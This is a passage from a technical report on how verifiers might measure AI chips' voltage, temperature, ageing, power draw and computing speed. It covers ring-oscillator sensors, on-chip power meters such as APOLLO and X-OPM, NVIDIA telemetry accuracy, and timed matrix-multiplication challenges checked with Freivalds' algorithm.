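If a gate's 0.3-volt threshold is off by 15 millivolts, the gate-delay formula from the previous section gives a change in delay of about 4% on a 0.75-volt supply and about 10% on a 0.5-volt supply. Longer rings average out some of this variation, so the shortest rings, which are also the fastest, are the least uniform. If each gate's delay varies at random by 4%, the delay of a 31-gate ring varies by 4% ÷ √31, or 0.7%, and that of a three-gate ring varies by 2.3%.

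Whole chips also differ in speed. In an example from Electronic Design, a ring oscillator has a nominal frequency of 10 to 12 GHz. A reading above 13 GHz indicates that the chip has fast transistors, and one below 9 GHz indicates slow ones. These limits are about 18% above and below the middle of the nominal range. Chips contain two complementary types of transistor, and one type can be fast while the other is slow, so designers may add a separate ring for each. Manufacturers can take these readings before and after packaging, and a verifier could use them as a baseline for each chip.

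Wires add another error. Halving a wire's width and thickness quadruples its resistance per unit length, so wires account for a growing share of the delay on long paths as nodes shrink. A sensor built as a ring of tightly packed gates contains very little wire and can fail to capture this. Wire resistance also rises with temperature but barely depends on the supply voltage, whereas gate delay depends strongly on voltage. A sensor made only of gates can therefore track the voltage correctly and still give the wrong timing slack for the chip's real paths.

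The supply voltage varies across a chip because it drops as current flows through the power wiring. A chip that draws 700 watts at 0.75 volts carries about 930 amperes. If all that current passed through a resistance of just 50 millionths of an ohm, the voltage would fall by 47 millivolts. Synopsys, which sells on-chip sensors, says these drops are a particular problem for AI chips. A sensor beside an idle block can measure its local voltage correctly while the busy arithmetic units run at a noticeably lower voltage.

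Low supply voltages also make it harder to measure temperature. Many of the most accurate on-chip thermometers use bipolar transistors, a different type from the ones in logic gates, because their voltage changes predictably with temperature. Lien and colleagues note that these thermometers typically need at least 1 volt. They add that the polysilicon resistors in some alternative sensors will not be available on advanced nodes, and they built their own sensor from resistors and capacitors in the chip's wiring layers.

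In *A 0.8-V BJT-Based Temperature Sensor*, Tang, Yu and colleagues kept the bipolar transistors and added a circuit that boosts the voltage. The circuit let their 22 nm sensor work on a supply as low as 0.8 volts. Without it, the sensor had errors of more than 10 °C at low temperatures on a 0.9-volt supply. The new sensor takes up a twenty-fifth of the area of an earlier sensor of the same type on a 180 nm process, but its error is ±0.4 °C, compared with ±0.15 °C for the earlier one. Tang and colleagues attribute the larger error mainly to the poorer quality of bipolar transistors on the 22 nm process. The comparison between nodes is unusually clean because both sensors use the same sensing principle and type of calibration.

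### When heat makes gates faster

Heat affects gate delay in two opposing ways. It lowers the mobility of the charge carriers (how easily they move through the silicon), which slows the gates. It also lowers the threshold voltage, which speeds them up. Adding mobility to the earlier formula gives:

gate delay ∝ V ÷ (mobility × (V − V_t)^1.3)

Khwaira and colleagues, who irradiated the CERN detector chip, give an approximation in which mobility is inversely proportional to the absolute temperature raised to a power between 1.2 and 2. If the power is 1.2 and the threshold voltage falls by 1 millivolt per degree, warming the chip from 25 to 85 °C makes its gates about 6% slower at 0.75 volts but 11% faster at 0.5 volts. The effects of lower mobility and lower threshold voltage cancel at about 0.63 volts.

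At the voltage where heat's opposing effects on speed cancel, a ring oscillator measures voltage well but can't measure temperature. Well above that voltage, heat always slows the ring. At 1.22 volts, the rings on the CERN chip slowed steadily as the temperature rose from −40 to 60 °C. *Performance-Aware Predictive-Model-Based On-Chip Body-Bias Regulation Strategy for an ULP Multi-Core Cluster* (2020) reports that the effect of temperature on a 28 nm processor is about 4% at 0.7 volts.

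 A chip under DVFS may come close to the crossover or pass it as its voltage changes, so calibration has to cover several voltages.

### One-point and two-point calibration

Suppose a sensor's reading follows a straight line:

reading = offset + slope × true value

A *one-point trim* compares the sensor with a trusted instrument at one temperature and corrects the offset. A *two-point trim* uses two temperatures and corrects the slope as well. If a thermometer reads 2 °C too high at 25 °C and its slope is 2% too steep, a one-point trim at 25 °C removes the 2 °C offset but leaves an error of 1.2 °C at 85 °C. A two-point trim removes both errors and leaves only the error from curvature in the sensor's response.

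Tang and colleagues tested 23 sensors from −40 to 125 °C and found an error of ±1.25 °C before trimming and ±0.4 °C after a one-point trim. Both figures are three standard deviations (3σ), a range that should contain 99.7% of sensors if the errors follow a normal distribution. A standard deviation calculated from 23 samples is uncertain by about 15%. All 23 sensors came from one batch, so the test provides little information about differences between batches.

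A sensor's stated accuracy also depends on the statistic used. *A 0.6V-1.8V Compact Temperature Sensor with 0.24°C Resolution, ±1.4°C Inaccuracy* (2022) reports measurements of 20 chips made on a 180 nm process and trimmed at 10 and 90 °C. The largest error in the sample was 1.45 °C, but the 3σ range was about ±2 °C. When the sensor was calibrated at only one supply voltage, its reading shifted by 8.21 °C per volt, so a 50 mV drop would add an error of about 0.4 °C. The same drop would shift the reading of Tang and colleagues' sensor by less than 0.1 °C at room temperature.

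Calibration takes time because the chip has to settle at a known temperature, and a two-point trim requires this twice. Pertijs, Makinwa and colleagues developed faster alternatives after observing that most of the error comes from the sensor's internal voltage reference. Engineers can use an accurate external voltage in its place. When two bipolar transistors have a fixed ratio of current densities, the difference between their voltages depends almost entirely on temperature. Comparing that difference with the external voltage gives the chip's temperature, so no oven is needed to hold the chip at a known one.

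Delay sensors need calibration against the chip's real speed. For the 28 nm processor, the engineers held the temperature constant, raised the clock until the chip failed, and then adjusted the model that predicts maximum speed from on-chip monitors. At 0.7 volts, calibrating for the type of chip cut the model's error by a factor of 2.4, according to *Performance-Aware Predictive-Model-Based On-Chip Body-Bias Regulation Strategy for an ULP Multi-Core Cluster*.

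The factory can store the corrections in write-once memory. A verifier could also keep its own copy and check whether the stored values have changed. There may be little to store. Tang and colleagues used one fitting coefficient for all their sensors, and the one-point trim added a single offset per sensor.

### Separating voltage from temperature

One ring can't distinguish a voltage change from a temperature change, but two rings with different sensitivities can. Take the ring from the earlier examples, on a 0.75-volt supply, and a second ring with a higher threshold voltage of 0.45 volts. For small changes, their frequencies change roughly as follows, with ΔV in millivolts and ΔT in degrees:

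- first ring: change in % = 0.16 × ΔV − 0.10 × ΔT
- second ring: change in % = 0.30 × ΔV + 0.03 × ΔT

If the first ring slows by 10% and the second by 14.4%, the only solution is a voltage drop of 50 millivolts and a temperature rise of 20 °C. An error of 0.1% in each frequency would shift these answers by at most 0.4 millivolts and 1.3 °C.

This works only if the rings respond differently to voltage and temperature. If the second ring had sensitivities of 0.18 and −0.10, the same 0.1% errors could shift the estimates by 10 millivolts and 17 °C. Two rings also can't identify a third cause, such as ageing, without another ring or a fresh calibration.

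A summary from the VLSI Symposium (2026), a chip-design conference, describes a sensor that uses this approach on two recent Intel processes, Intel 3 and 18A. The sensor counts the oscillations of two rings and calculates temperature and voltage from the counts. Intel used the readings to slow the chip when it became too hot.

### What averaging removes

Averaging many sensors reduces errors that are independent of one another, but leaves any error that they share:

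total error = √(shared error² + independent error² ÷ number of sensors)

If a copy of NVIDIA's 16 nm test chip is 6% off the norm and each ring has an independent error of 1.5%, the total error is about 6.2% with one ring and 6.0% with the average of 100 rings. Averaging almost eliminates the differences between rings, but only calibration can remove the 6% error shared by all the rings. A wrong reference clock or calibration temperature would likewise affect every sensor on the chip.

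Averaging across chips has a similar limit. Chips from the same batch share errors, so the average of a thousand chips from one slow batch would still be slow. When Ashmanskas and colleagues investigated their failing detector chips, they found that the failures were concentrated in certain batches and on certain wafers within them, and were more common towards the edge of a wafer.

Averaging repeated readings from one sensor removes only random noise. When Tang and colleagues lengthened their sensor's measurement time from 0.8 to 6.4 milliseconds, the smallest temperature difference it could detect fell from 0.088 to 0.005 °C, but its error stayed at ±0.4 °C. Designers can sometimes turn a fixed error into one that averages out. The same team cut the untrimmed error from ±1.8 to ±1.25 °C by regularly swapping the roles of two halves of the circuit that were meant to be identical.

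### Published errors from 28 nm to 2 nm

Most published error figures for recent nodes are for temperature, and the 2 nm figures come from vendors. proteanTecs advertises a 2 nm sensor accurate to ±1.0 °C and ±1.5% of voltage. In an announcement carried by SemiWiki, an industry news site, Analog Bits includes sensors with an untrimmed error of ±3.5 °C in its range for TSMC's 2 nm-class N2P process. A dash in the table means that the published title, summary or announcement doesn't give that detail.

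| Process | Source | Reported error | Measured or simulated | Chips and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | Memory-chip sensor (2020), cited by Tang and colleagues | ±0.9 °C (3σ) | — | — |
| 22 nm | Tang and colleagues | ±1.25 °C (3σ) | Measured | 23 from one batch, untrimmed |
| 22 nm | Tang and colleagues | ±0.4 °C (3σ) | Measured | 23 from one batch, one-point trim |
| 22 nm FinFET | Hybrid sensor (2018), cited by Tang and colleagues | ±1.07 °C | — | — |
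| 16 nm FinFET | *A 700 µm² ring oscillator based thermal sensor* | ±1.5 °C (peak-to-peak) | — | — |
| Node not named | Lien and colleagues | ±1 °C | — | — |
| 5 nm and 3 nm | Synopsys | — | Test chips designed | — |
| Intel 3 and 18A | VLSI Symposium | — | Measured | — |
| 2 nm | proteanTecs | ±1.0 °C, ±1.5% of voltage | Vendor's claim | — |
| TSMC N2P | SemiWiki | ±3.5 °C | Vendor's claim | Untrimmed |

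These designs differ too much to show a trend. Some errors are 3σ estimates, others are the extremes of a sample, and the temperature ranges differ. Researchers partly correct for these differences by dividing the full width of the error by the width of the temperature range. That gives 0.5% for Tang and colleagues' trimmed sensor, 1.3% for Lien and colleagues' and 2.3% for the 16 nm one. But the ratio doesn't include area or calibration, and the 16 nm sensor is 14 times smaller than the 22 nm one.

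Accuracy also continues to improve through better design. *A Background-Calibrated NPN-Based Temperature Sensor with 0.05°C (3σ) Inaccuracy* (2026) describes a sensor that corrects some of its own errors during operation and achieves a ratio of 0.05% after a one-point trim. Makinwa maintains a database of temperature sensor designs going back to 1989, *Smart Temperature Sensor Survey*. Among the papers he highlights whose titles name a process, most used 65 nm or older, so they are weak evidence about what is possible at 3 nm.

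Vendors' claims about sensors at 2 nm need independent checking. Sever (2025), in *Thermal Sensing Headache Finally Over for 2nm and Beyond*, argues that traditional sensors become less practical below 3 nm, and his employer, proteanTecs, says that ring-oscillator sensors fall short at 2 nm. Yet Intel built its sensor from two ring oscillators on 18A (named for 1.8 nm). Without an error figure from Intel, this shows that such sensors still work on that process but not how accurate they are. Synopsys planned to share detailed test results from its 5 nm and 3 nm chips with customers, and a verifier would need similar access.

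If the vendors' figures are correct, their sensors are accurate enough for estimating energy. A 1.5% error in voltage causes an error of about 3% in energy per operation. On a delay sensor as sensitive to heat as the POWER7's, a temperature error of 3.5 °C would cause a voltage error of 7 millivolts, or about 1% of a 0.75-volt supply.

### Ageing as drift

Transistors keep changing after calibration. While a transistor is on, charge gradually becomes trapped in its insulating layer and raises the transistor's threshold voltage, an effect called bias temperature instability. Switching also damages this layer when fast-moving charge carriers strike it.

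In a common approximation, the rise in threshold voltage is proportional to time raised to a small power, often around 0.2. A chip in constant use would then undergo 44% of its five-year drift in the first month and only 4% in the fifth year. If the total rise reached 10 millivolts, the example ring would slow by about 3%, and a verifier relying on the original calibration would mistake this for an 18-millivolt drop in supply voltage. A second calibration after the first few months would correct for much of the drift, but someone would have to do it on a chip the operator already has.

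### Ageing as a record of use

The same drift could show how long a chip has been running. A *silicon odometer* contains two matched ring oscillators. One ages while the chip runs, and the other stays off except during measurements. Both rings have the same voltage and temperature during a reading, so comparing their frequencies cancels out most of the effect of those conditions.

The circuit measures the small difference between the two rings' frequencies. If the fresh ring runs at 1,000 MHz and the aged one at 990 MHz, they drift in and out of step 10 million times per second, and the circuit counts 100 cycles of the fresh ring each time. If the aged ring slows by another 0.1 MHz, the count falls to 99, so the circuit can detect a slowdown of 0.01%.

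Converting the slowdown into hours is much less precise. If the slowdown grows in proportion to time to the power of 0.2, time grows in proportion to the fifth power of the slowdown. Suppose a chip has slowed by 5% after five years and the measurement is off by up to 0.5 percentage points, a tenth of the slowdown. The estimated age could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 years (0.9⁵ to 1.1⁵ times the true age). With an error of up to 0.1 points, the range would be about 4.5 to 5.5 years. Both ranges assume that the ageing law is exactly right and that the chip always ran under the same conditions.

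Temperature and voltage affect how fast a chip ages. If running hotter increased the drift by 20%, the chip would appear about 2.5 times as old as it really was. Two chips with the same history can also age differently, and transistors partly recover when they are off.

Khwaira and colleagues' irradiation test shows some of these problems on a real chip, although radiation damage differs from ordinary ageing. The increase in gate delay was proportional to the radiation dose only when corrected for supply voltage. Uncorrected readings would have understated the final dose by about a sixth. Rings with narrow transistors slowed more than rings with wide ones. The delay then fell slightly while the chip sat powered at 0 °C, and much further after a period without power. A verifier reading only the final delay would have underestimated the dose, and a long shutdown could similarly erase part of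 an odometer's record.

An odometer is best at detecting the first weeks of use, when drift is fastest. Its reading could contradict an operator's claim that a chip has sat unused in storage, but it could hardly distinguish a fourth year of operation from a fifth. It also records hours under power, including time when the arithmetic units were idle, so multiplying those hours by the chip's peak speed gives only a rough upper bound on its computing work.

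## Power meters and telemetry inside the chip

Power readings are a better guide than running hours to how much computing a chip did, because a chip draws much more power when its arithmetic units are busy. Most data-centre chips already monitor their own power to stay within heat and current limits.

There are two main ways to determine a chip's power draw. A sensor can measure the electric current flowing to the chip, or a circuit on the chip can estimate power from how often selected signals switch. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) reports that NVIDIA's older and cheaper graphics cards estimated power from internal activity, while its newer and more expensive ones measure current.

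### Measuring the current

Power is voltage multiplied by current. A sensor can measure voltage directly, but it usually has to convert current into a voltage first. The common method is to put a resistor with a very low, known resistance (a shunt) in the supply line. The voltage across the shunt is proportional to the current.

Yang and colleagues took several cards apart and found that on one of them, the 12-volt supply passes through 5-milliohm shunts before it reaches the regulators that lower it to the voltage the processor needs. If 10 amperes flow through a shunt, the voltage across it is 50 millivolts, and the card calculates a power of 12 × 10 = 120 watts. If the shunt's true resistance were 5.25 milliohms, the same current would produce 52.5 millivolts and the card would report 126 watts. The reading would be 5% too high at every power level, so the error in watts would grow with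 the load.

The sensor is on the circuit board rather than on the chip, so its reading also includes power used by the memory and lost in the regulators. An A100 updates its power reading only about ten times per second, and at 1.41 GHz the chip goes through about 141 million cycles between updates. Analogue sensors on the chip can be accurate, but they need converters that take up a lot of area, as Xie (2022) notes in *Intelligent Circuit Design and Implementation with Machine Learning*. Designers who want a reading every few cycles therefore tend to estimate power from the chip's activity.

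### Estimating power from switching signals

A chip's switching power in any cycle depends on which of its wires and gates change state. Monitoring all of them would be impractical, but many switch together, so monitoring a few hundred signals can be enough to estimate the total switching power.

Some power estimates use the performance counters that processors already have, which count events such as completed instructions. The counters add almost nothing to the chip's area, but Xie points out that engineers have to choose suitable events by hand for each design. The counters also register events several cycles late, so they only work for estimating average power over long periods. His alternative, APOLLO, automatically chooses signals for an on-chip meter that estimates power every cycle.

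APOLLO starts with examples of the chip at work. A search program begins with short random sequences of instructions, simulates how much power each would draw, and combines and alters those that draw the most to make the next generation. Power draw rises from low in the early generations to near the maximum in the later ones, so the examples cover a wide range. In four days this produced more than 1,000 small programs, of which Xie used about 300.

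For each simulated cycle, APOLLO records the chip's power and whether each signal changed (1) or stayed the same (0). It then looks for a weighted sum of the signals that reproduces the power:

estimated power = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Qx_Q

Here x is the 0 or 1 for each signal, w is its weight in watts, and Q is the number of signals in the sum. To keep Q small, the fitting procedure minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, and APOLLO keeps the signals with nonzero weights.

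The choice of penalty affects which signals the model keeps. The most common penalty, called Lasso, shrinks every weight at the same rate, so a penalty strong enough to eliminate nearly all the signals also distorts the weights of the important ones. APOLLO instead uses the minimax concave penalty, which does not shrink weights above a threshold. After choosing the signals, APOLLO discards the weights and fits new ones with a much weaker penalty.

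Suppose a meter tracks three signals, which are the clock of a vector unit (which does arithmetic on several numbers at once), a command to load data from memory, and a data bus. In simulation, the power is 4 watts in a cycle where only the clock switches, 6 watts where the clock and the load command switch, and 5 watts where the clock and the bus switch. The weights are then 4 watts for the clock, 2 for the load command and 1 for the bus. If all three signals switch in a fourth cycle, the model predicts 7 watts. If the simulator gives 7.4 watts, the prediction is about 5% too low. With thousands of cycles, no set of weights matches every one, so the procedure chooses the weights that fit best overall.

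On the finished chip, the meter applies these weights to the signals as they switch:

| Cycle | Vector clock (4 W) | Load command (2 W) | Data bus (1 W) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 W |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 W |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 W |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 W |

The total is 18 watts, so the average over four cycles is 4.5 watts. Each signal either adds its weight or doesn't, so the circuit doesn't need to multiply. A few simple gates let the stored weight through when the signal switches, and adders sum the weights. Dividing by four only requires dropping the last two binary digits of the total, which is why designers average over a power of two cycles, such as 2, 4 or 8. Dropping those digits here would round 4.5 down to 4, but real meters store their weights in much finer units.

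### APOLLO's accuracy

Xie tested APOLLO on the designs of two commercial processors from Arm. For the Neoverse N1, a server processor, APOLLO selected 159 signals from more than 500,000. On 12 programs that the processor's designers had written by hand and Xie had not used for fitting, its estimates for individual cycles had a root-mean-square error of 9.4% of the average power. Averaged over all 12 programs, the estimated power was within 0.6% of the simulated value, because most of the errors in the cycles cancelled out. On the Cortex-A77, a processor for phones and laptops, about 300 signals gave an error of 8%.

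The meter would add little to a chip's area or power consumption. On the Neoverse N1, its circuits take up 0.2% of the gate area, and the circuits and the wiring that brings signals to them increase power consumption by 0.9%. Each estimate is ready two cycles after the activity it describes.

These figures come entirely from simulation. Xie compared APOLLO with a commercial power simulator set up for a 7 nm process, so the 9.4% doesn't include any difference between the simulator and a real chip. The test also covered only 15,000 cycles, which would take 5 microseconds on a 3 GHz processor.

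Xie's model covers only switching power at a constant voltage and leaves out leakage, which depends little on the program. This suits power management, which has to react to changes in activity, but an auditor adding up a chip's energy would need to include leakage and correct for the voltage. If the supply fell from 0.75 to 0.70 volts, each switching event would use 13% less energy, and a meter calibrated for 0.75 volts would overestimate switching power by about 15%. An on-chip meter therefore also needs a voltage sensor, such as the delay circuits described earlier.

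### Programs unlike the ones used for fitting

A model of this kind can fail on new programs because it relies on correlations. The fitting procedure may choose a bus that uses little energy but happened to be busy whenever power was high. In another program, the bus could be busy while power is low. *X-OPM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that fully automatic methods never check for this, and that the problem is serious because designers can't change the choice of signals after the chip goes into production.

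X-OPM gives the chip's designers a larger role. They first sort signals into control signals, which start and stop parts of the chip; configuration signals, which select a mode of operation; and data. For data, X-OPM counts how many bits change from one cycle to the next. It then looks for combinations of signals that affect power together, such as when a multiplier is switched on, in a certain mode and receiving new data. The designers reject combinations that make no physical sense, and X-OPM puts the rest into a weighted sum in which no weight can be negative.

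Jiang and colleagues applied this to the C906, a small processor with a vector unit, laid out for a 28 nm process. They fitted the model to programs that check individual functions of the chip and tested it on complete benchmark programs, which is a harder test than splitting one set of programs at random. X-OPM achieved an R² (the share of the variation in power that a model accounts for) of 0.955, compared with 0.886 to 0.916 for four general-purpose models that used the unprocessed signals.

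That result is for the full model with 372 signals. To save area, Jiang and colleagues used only 30 signals in the version meant for the chip, which had an R² of about 0.89. Its typical error is therefore about a third of the power's normal fluctuation (√0.11), up from about a fifth for the full model. According to the abstract, the added area is below 0.1% of the processor, but the measurements in the paper put it at 0.61%. Jiang and colleagues also claim in the abstract that APOLLO fails on some of the test programs, but they compare X-OPM only with the four general-purpose models, so their evidence against APOLLO is indirect.

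X-OPM also underestimates the highest power levels, with estimates that level off near 100 milliwatts even when the simulated power is higher. Such peaks are rare in the fitting data because they require many parts of the chip to be busy at once, and the programs that cause them take the longest to simulate. Jiang and colleagues explain that the fitting procedure estimates the average power associated with each signal, so it is least accurate where it has the fewest examples. This matters for AI chips because they run dense arithmetic near their power limits for weeks.

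Accuracy also depends on the type of circuit. *PowerScope* (Balasubramanian et al., 2026) estimates power at several points within each clock cycle, to aid chip design rather than to serve as an on-chip meter. On programs not used to train the model, the average error was 9%, ranging from 2.8% for a simple adder to 17.8% for a circuit that squares numbers; the error for a multiply-add unit was 13.2%. The model uses decision trees because a weighted sum can't capture glitches, the brief extra switching that occurs when signals reach a gate at slightly different times. Xie considers glitches a small part of total power, so the researchers disagree about how much a weighted sum leaves out.

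| Design | Process | Signals | Error on new programs | Time resolution | Added area | Added power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO on Neoverse N1 (Xie) | 7 nm | 159 | 9.4% | One cycle | 0.2% for the circuit | 0.9% |
| APOLLO on Cortex-A77 (Xie) | 7 nm | About 300 | 8% | One cycle | — | — |
| X-OPM, full model (Jiang and colleagues) | 28 nm | 372 | R² of 0.955 | One to several cycles | — | — |
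| X-OPM, reduced model (Jiang and colleagues) | 28 nm | 30 | R² of about 0.89 | Several cycles | 0.61% | — |
| PowerScope (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | 22 nm | Varies by circuit | 9% on average | Within a cycle | Design tool only | Design tool only |

None of the results in the table comes from a finished chip. Other designs use similar methods. DEEP, which Zhai, Cai and Yu published in 2022, fits a weighted sum. According to Balasubramanian and colleagues, it selects its signals with the same penalty as APOLLO. COBIT (2025) uses decision trees, which can represent conditions such as one clock switch depending on another. Jiang and colleagues also cite PROPHET (2024), a meter for the matrix-arithmetic unit of an AI processor that relies only on how many bits change on the data buses. Of these designs, PROPHET is the closest to what a verifier would want on a data-centre GPU.

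### What NVIDIA's power readings cover

Yang and colleagues studied the power readings from NVIDIA's software on more than 70 cards of over 25 models. For the roughly 20 cards they had physical access to, they also placed an external meter between the power supply and the card. The meter took 5,000 samples per second.

At steady power, most cards' readings were within about 5% of the external meter's, which would be 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. NVIDIA's documentation listed an accuracy of 5 watts, but the error grew with the load, as it would if the shunts were slightly off their nominal resistance. Yang and colleagues found no pattern in the error by model or manufacturer, and it could differ between two cards of the same model.

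Some of the 5% may come from the external meter. Its rated error of half an ampere is 2% of the current at 300 watts, and it missed up to 10 watts that reach the card by another route.

However, each card's error was very consistent. On an RTX 3090, a gaming card, readings at seven power levels fell almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the external meter's. A verifier could therefore calibrate each card once and correct its later readings. For example, if a card reported 0.95 times the true power plus 2 watts, a reading of 382 watts would mean a true power of 400 watts.

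Timing causes larger errors than the shunts do. To find out how much of the time each card measures, Yang and colleagues ran a program that alternated between high and low power, completing one cycle in the time between updates to the power reading. A reading averaged over that whole interval would stay halfway between the two levels. The RTX 3090's reading did, but the A100's swung up and down, so the A100 must average over only part of the interval. The researchers then compared the readings with simulated averages of different lengths to find the best match.

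| Cards | Time between updates | Time averaged | Share of run time sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta generations, including the V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| Turing generation | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| RTX 3090, "instant" reading | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| H100, "instant" reading | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |

The A100 thus does not measure its power draw for three-quarters of the time. In one test, Yang and colleagues ran the same short program four times on an A100 and got readings from 80 to 200 watts. The H100's default reading is instead an average over the past second, so it smooths out short changes and is slow to reflect them. The period a reading covers can also depend on the driver version. On most other cards of the A100's generation, the default reading covered one second, then 100 milliseconds in one version released in 2023, then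 one second again. Power logs are therefore hard to compare unless they also record the driver version.

Yang and colleagues suggest several corrections for measuring a program's energy use:

- repeat the program many times;
- discard readings from the first moments, when the average still includes the time before the program started;
- shift the remaining readings earlier to make up for the delay;
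- on cards that sample only part of the time, insert short pauses so that the sensor catches different parts of the program.

In tests, the corrections reduced the error in measured energy by 35% on average and by up to 65%. On the A100, for a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, adding pauses reduced the standard deviation of the error from as much as 30% to below 5%. But a verifier who monitors an operator's normal work doesn't control the programs, as a laboratory researcher does, and so can't repeat them or add pauses.

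### The A100's energy counter

The A100 also keeps a running total of the energy it has used, in millijoules. Subtracting the total at the start of a job from the total at the end gives the energy for the job, so nobody has to collect and average separate power readings.

Kimpson and colleagues used this counter for the A100 measurements described earlier. They found that NVIDIA publishes no accuracy specification for it, so they adopted ±5% as a working assumption. The software interface's documentation gives that figure only for power readings on the Fermi and Kepler generations, which are more than a decade old. NVIDIA also does not document whether the counter measures continuously or relies on the same 25-millisecond samples as the power reading, so they filled each measurement of about 1.5 seconds with steady, repeated work.

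They repeated their main measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2–3%. That suggests the counters are consistent with one another, but the comparison would not reveal an error common to all A100s. Yang and colleagues tested the power reading, not the counter, so their results don't show whether the counter is accurate either. Before relying on the counter, a verifier would need to test it against an external meter under both steady and varying loads.

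### From power management to audits

On-chip power meters are designed to react quickly. A sudden rise in current makes the supply voltage drop, and a chip that predicts the rise can slow its clock in time. Xie found that cycle-to-cycle changes in APOLLO's estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with changes in the simulated power. This is accurate enough to be useful, because a false alarm reduces performance only slightly.

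An auditor, by contrast, needs the total energy over weeks or months, and the operator chooses which programs run. Random errors in individual cycles would nearly cancel out in that total, but a meter that read 5% low on a certain program would still be 5% low after a month of running it. APOLLO's 0.6% error in average power applies to a mixture of 12 programs written by the processor's designers. The error could be larger for a program that an operator chose because the meter misreads its power.

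Data values are one source of consistent error. APOLLO treats a bus as having switched if any of its bits changed. Suppose that 32 bits of a 64-bit bus changed in a typical cycle during fitting, and that this used 1 watt. The meter would then add 1 watt whenever the bus switched, even though the bus would use about 2 watts if all 64 bits changed and about 0.03 watts if only one did. Kimpson and colleagues found that data values alone changed the energy per operation on the A100, an AI chip, by a factor of about 1.9. Counting the changed bits, as X-OPM does, would reduce this error but make the meter bigger.

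None of these papers reports the largest error that anyone could provoke, which would be a more useful figure for an audit. A chipmaker could look for it with the kind of search that APOLLO uses, but favour programs with the largest error instead of the highest power. The result would be a lower bound, since a more determined operator might find a program that causes a larger error.

A current sensor doesn't depend on guesses about the program, but it is on a board the operator owns. Yang and colleagues mention that hobbyists have modified the current sensing on their cards so that the cards draw more than their rated power. Signal-based meters are inside the silicon and harder to reach. But X-OPM stores its weights in rewritable memory so that engineers can refit them on the finished chip, and anyone who could change those weights could change the reading. Both kinds of meter would need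 a protected way to send their readings to the verifier.

A signal-based power estimate and a current sensor would be more useful together. A program that misled the estimate would not affect the sensor, and tampering with the board would not affect the estimate, so a lasting disagreement between them would be a reason to investigate. A signal-based meter could also record which number format the arithmetic units were using, which a current sensor cannot detect. X-OPM already monitors the signals that select a circuit's mode of operation, and similar signals on an AI chip would show the format. In Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, the format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, far more than anything else they varied.

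## Timed challenges that test how fast a chip computes

A verifier can also test a chip's speed without a sensor, by sending it a computing task and timing the answer. The verifier uses its own clock, so an operator can't distort the timing by changing a reference frequency or a sensor's stored settings. The task has to meet four conditions:

- its input is fresh and random, so the operator can't work out the answer in advance;
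- the verifier knows the least amount of work that will produce the answer;
- the verifier can check the answer cheaply;
- the answer has to arrive before a deadline.

Matrix multiplication is a natural choice for a timed challenge because AI chips spend most of their time on it. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the chip expands the seed into two matrices, A and B, by a fixed rule. The chip then multiplies them and returns the product, C.

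The verifier can check C without repeating the multiplication by using Freivalds' algorithm. The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the chip returned 23 instead of 22, the vector (1, 0) would not reveal the error, but with (1, 1) the first entry of C times r would be 42 instead of 41.

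A wrong product has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses five rounds, which lowers the chance to at most 1 in 32. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, five rounds take about 2,200 times fewer operations than the multiplication.

The check works only if the operator commits to an answer before learning the random vector. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a protocol for checking GPU matrix products in which the claimed product is fixed before the vector is drawn. Rounding also complicates the check, because two correct calculations can differ in their last digits. Monfared and colleagues suggest either exact arithmetic on whole numbers or a small tolerance. A loose tolerance could accept an answer computed in a faster,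 less precise number format, which would make the chip look faster than it is.

The minimum work needed to answer a challenge is also partly an assumption. The ordinary method needs about 2n³ operations for matrices with n rows and columns, but Strassen's algorithm, known since 1969, replaces eight block multiplications with seven. If an operator used one level of it, a verifier who assumed the ordinary method would overestimate the chip's speed by up to 14%. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) presents a scheme in which the operator chooses the matrices, so the work could be part of a real AI job. For large matrices, the scheme adds almost no computation to the multiplication, but its security depends on the unproven assumption that certain related random equations are hard to solve.

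### From response time to speed

Multiplying two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices takes 2 × 32,768³, or about 7.0 × 10¹³, operations. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the multiplication takes at least 71 milliseconds.

The product has about a billion entries and takes up 2.1 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 1.7 seconds, far longer than computing it. The chip can instead return a hash of the product before the deadline and send the full matrix later for checking. The hash is a short number that changes if any entry changes, so it also commits the operator to an answer.

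Suppose the hash arrives 110 milliseconds after the verifier sent the seed, and the network accounts for 10 to 30 milliseconds of that. The chip then took 80 to 100 milliseconds, so it ran at 704 to 880 trillion operations per second, or 71% to 89% of its peak. A longer task reduces this uncertainty. If the chip had to do 100 multiplications, each using the result of the one before, it would need at least 7.1 seconds, and the 20-millisecond uncertainty about the network would be at most about 0.3% of that time.

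A longer task doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the chip's efficiency, though. An H100 that reached 79% of its peak, as Kimpson and colleagues' A100 did, would take 90 milliseconds in the example. An H100 with a 10% slower clock would take the same time if its software reached 88% of the peak possible at that clock speed. The time also includes generating the matrices and hashing the result. A verifier can therefore infer how fast the chip did the task, but needs to know the software's efficiency to work out the clock speed.

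### SAGE

Researchers had already used timing to check what software a GPU is running. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) had an A100 run a program that starts from a random number and computes a checksum (a single number that depends on all the input data) of its own code. The program keeps all 108 of the chip's processor blocks busy, so an attacker who altered it would either get the wrong checksum or need extra instructions, which take time.

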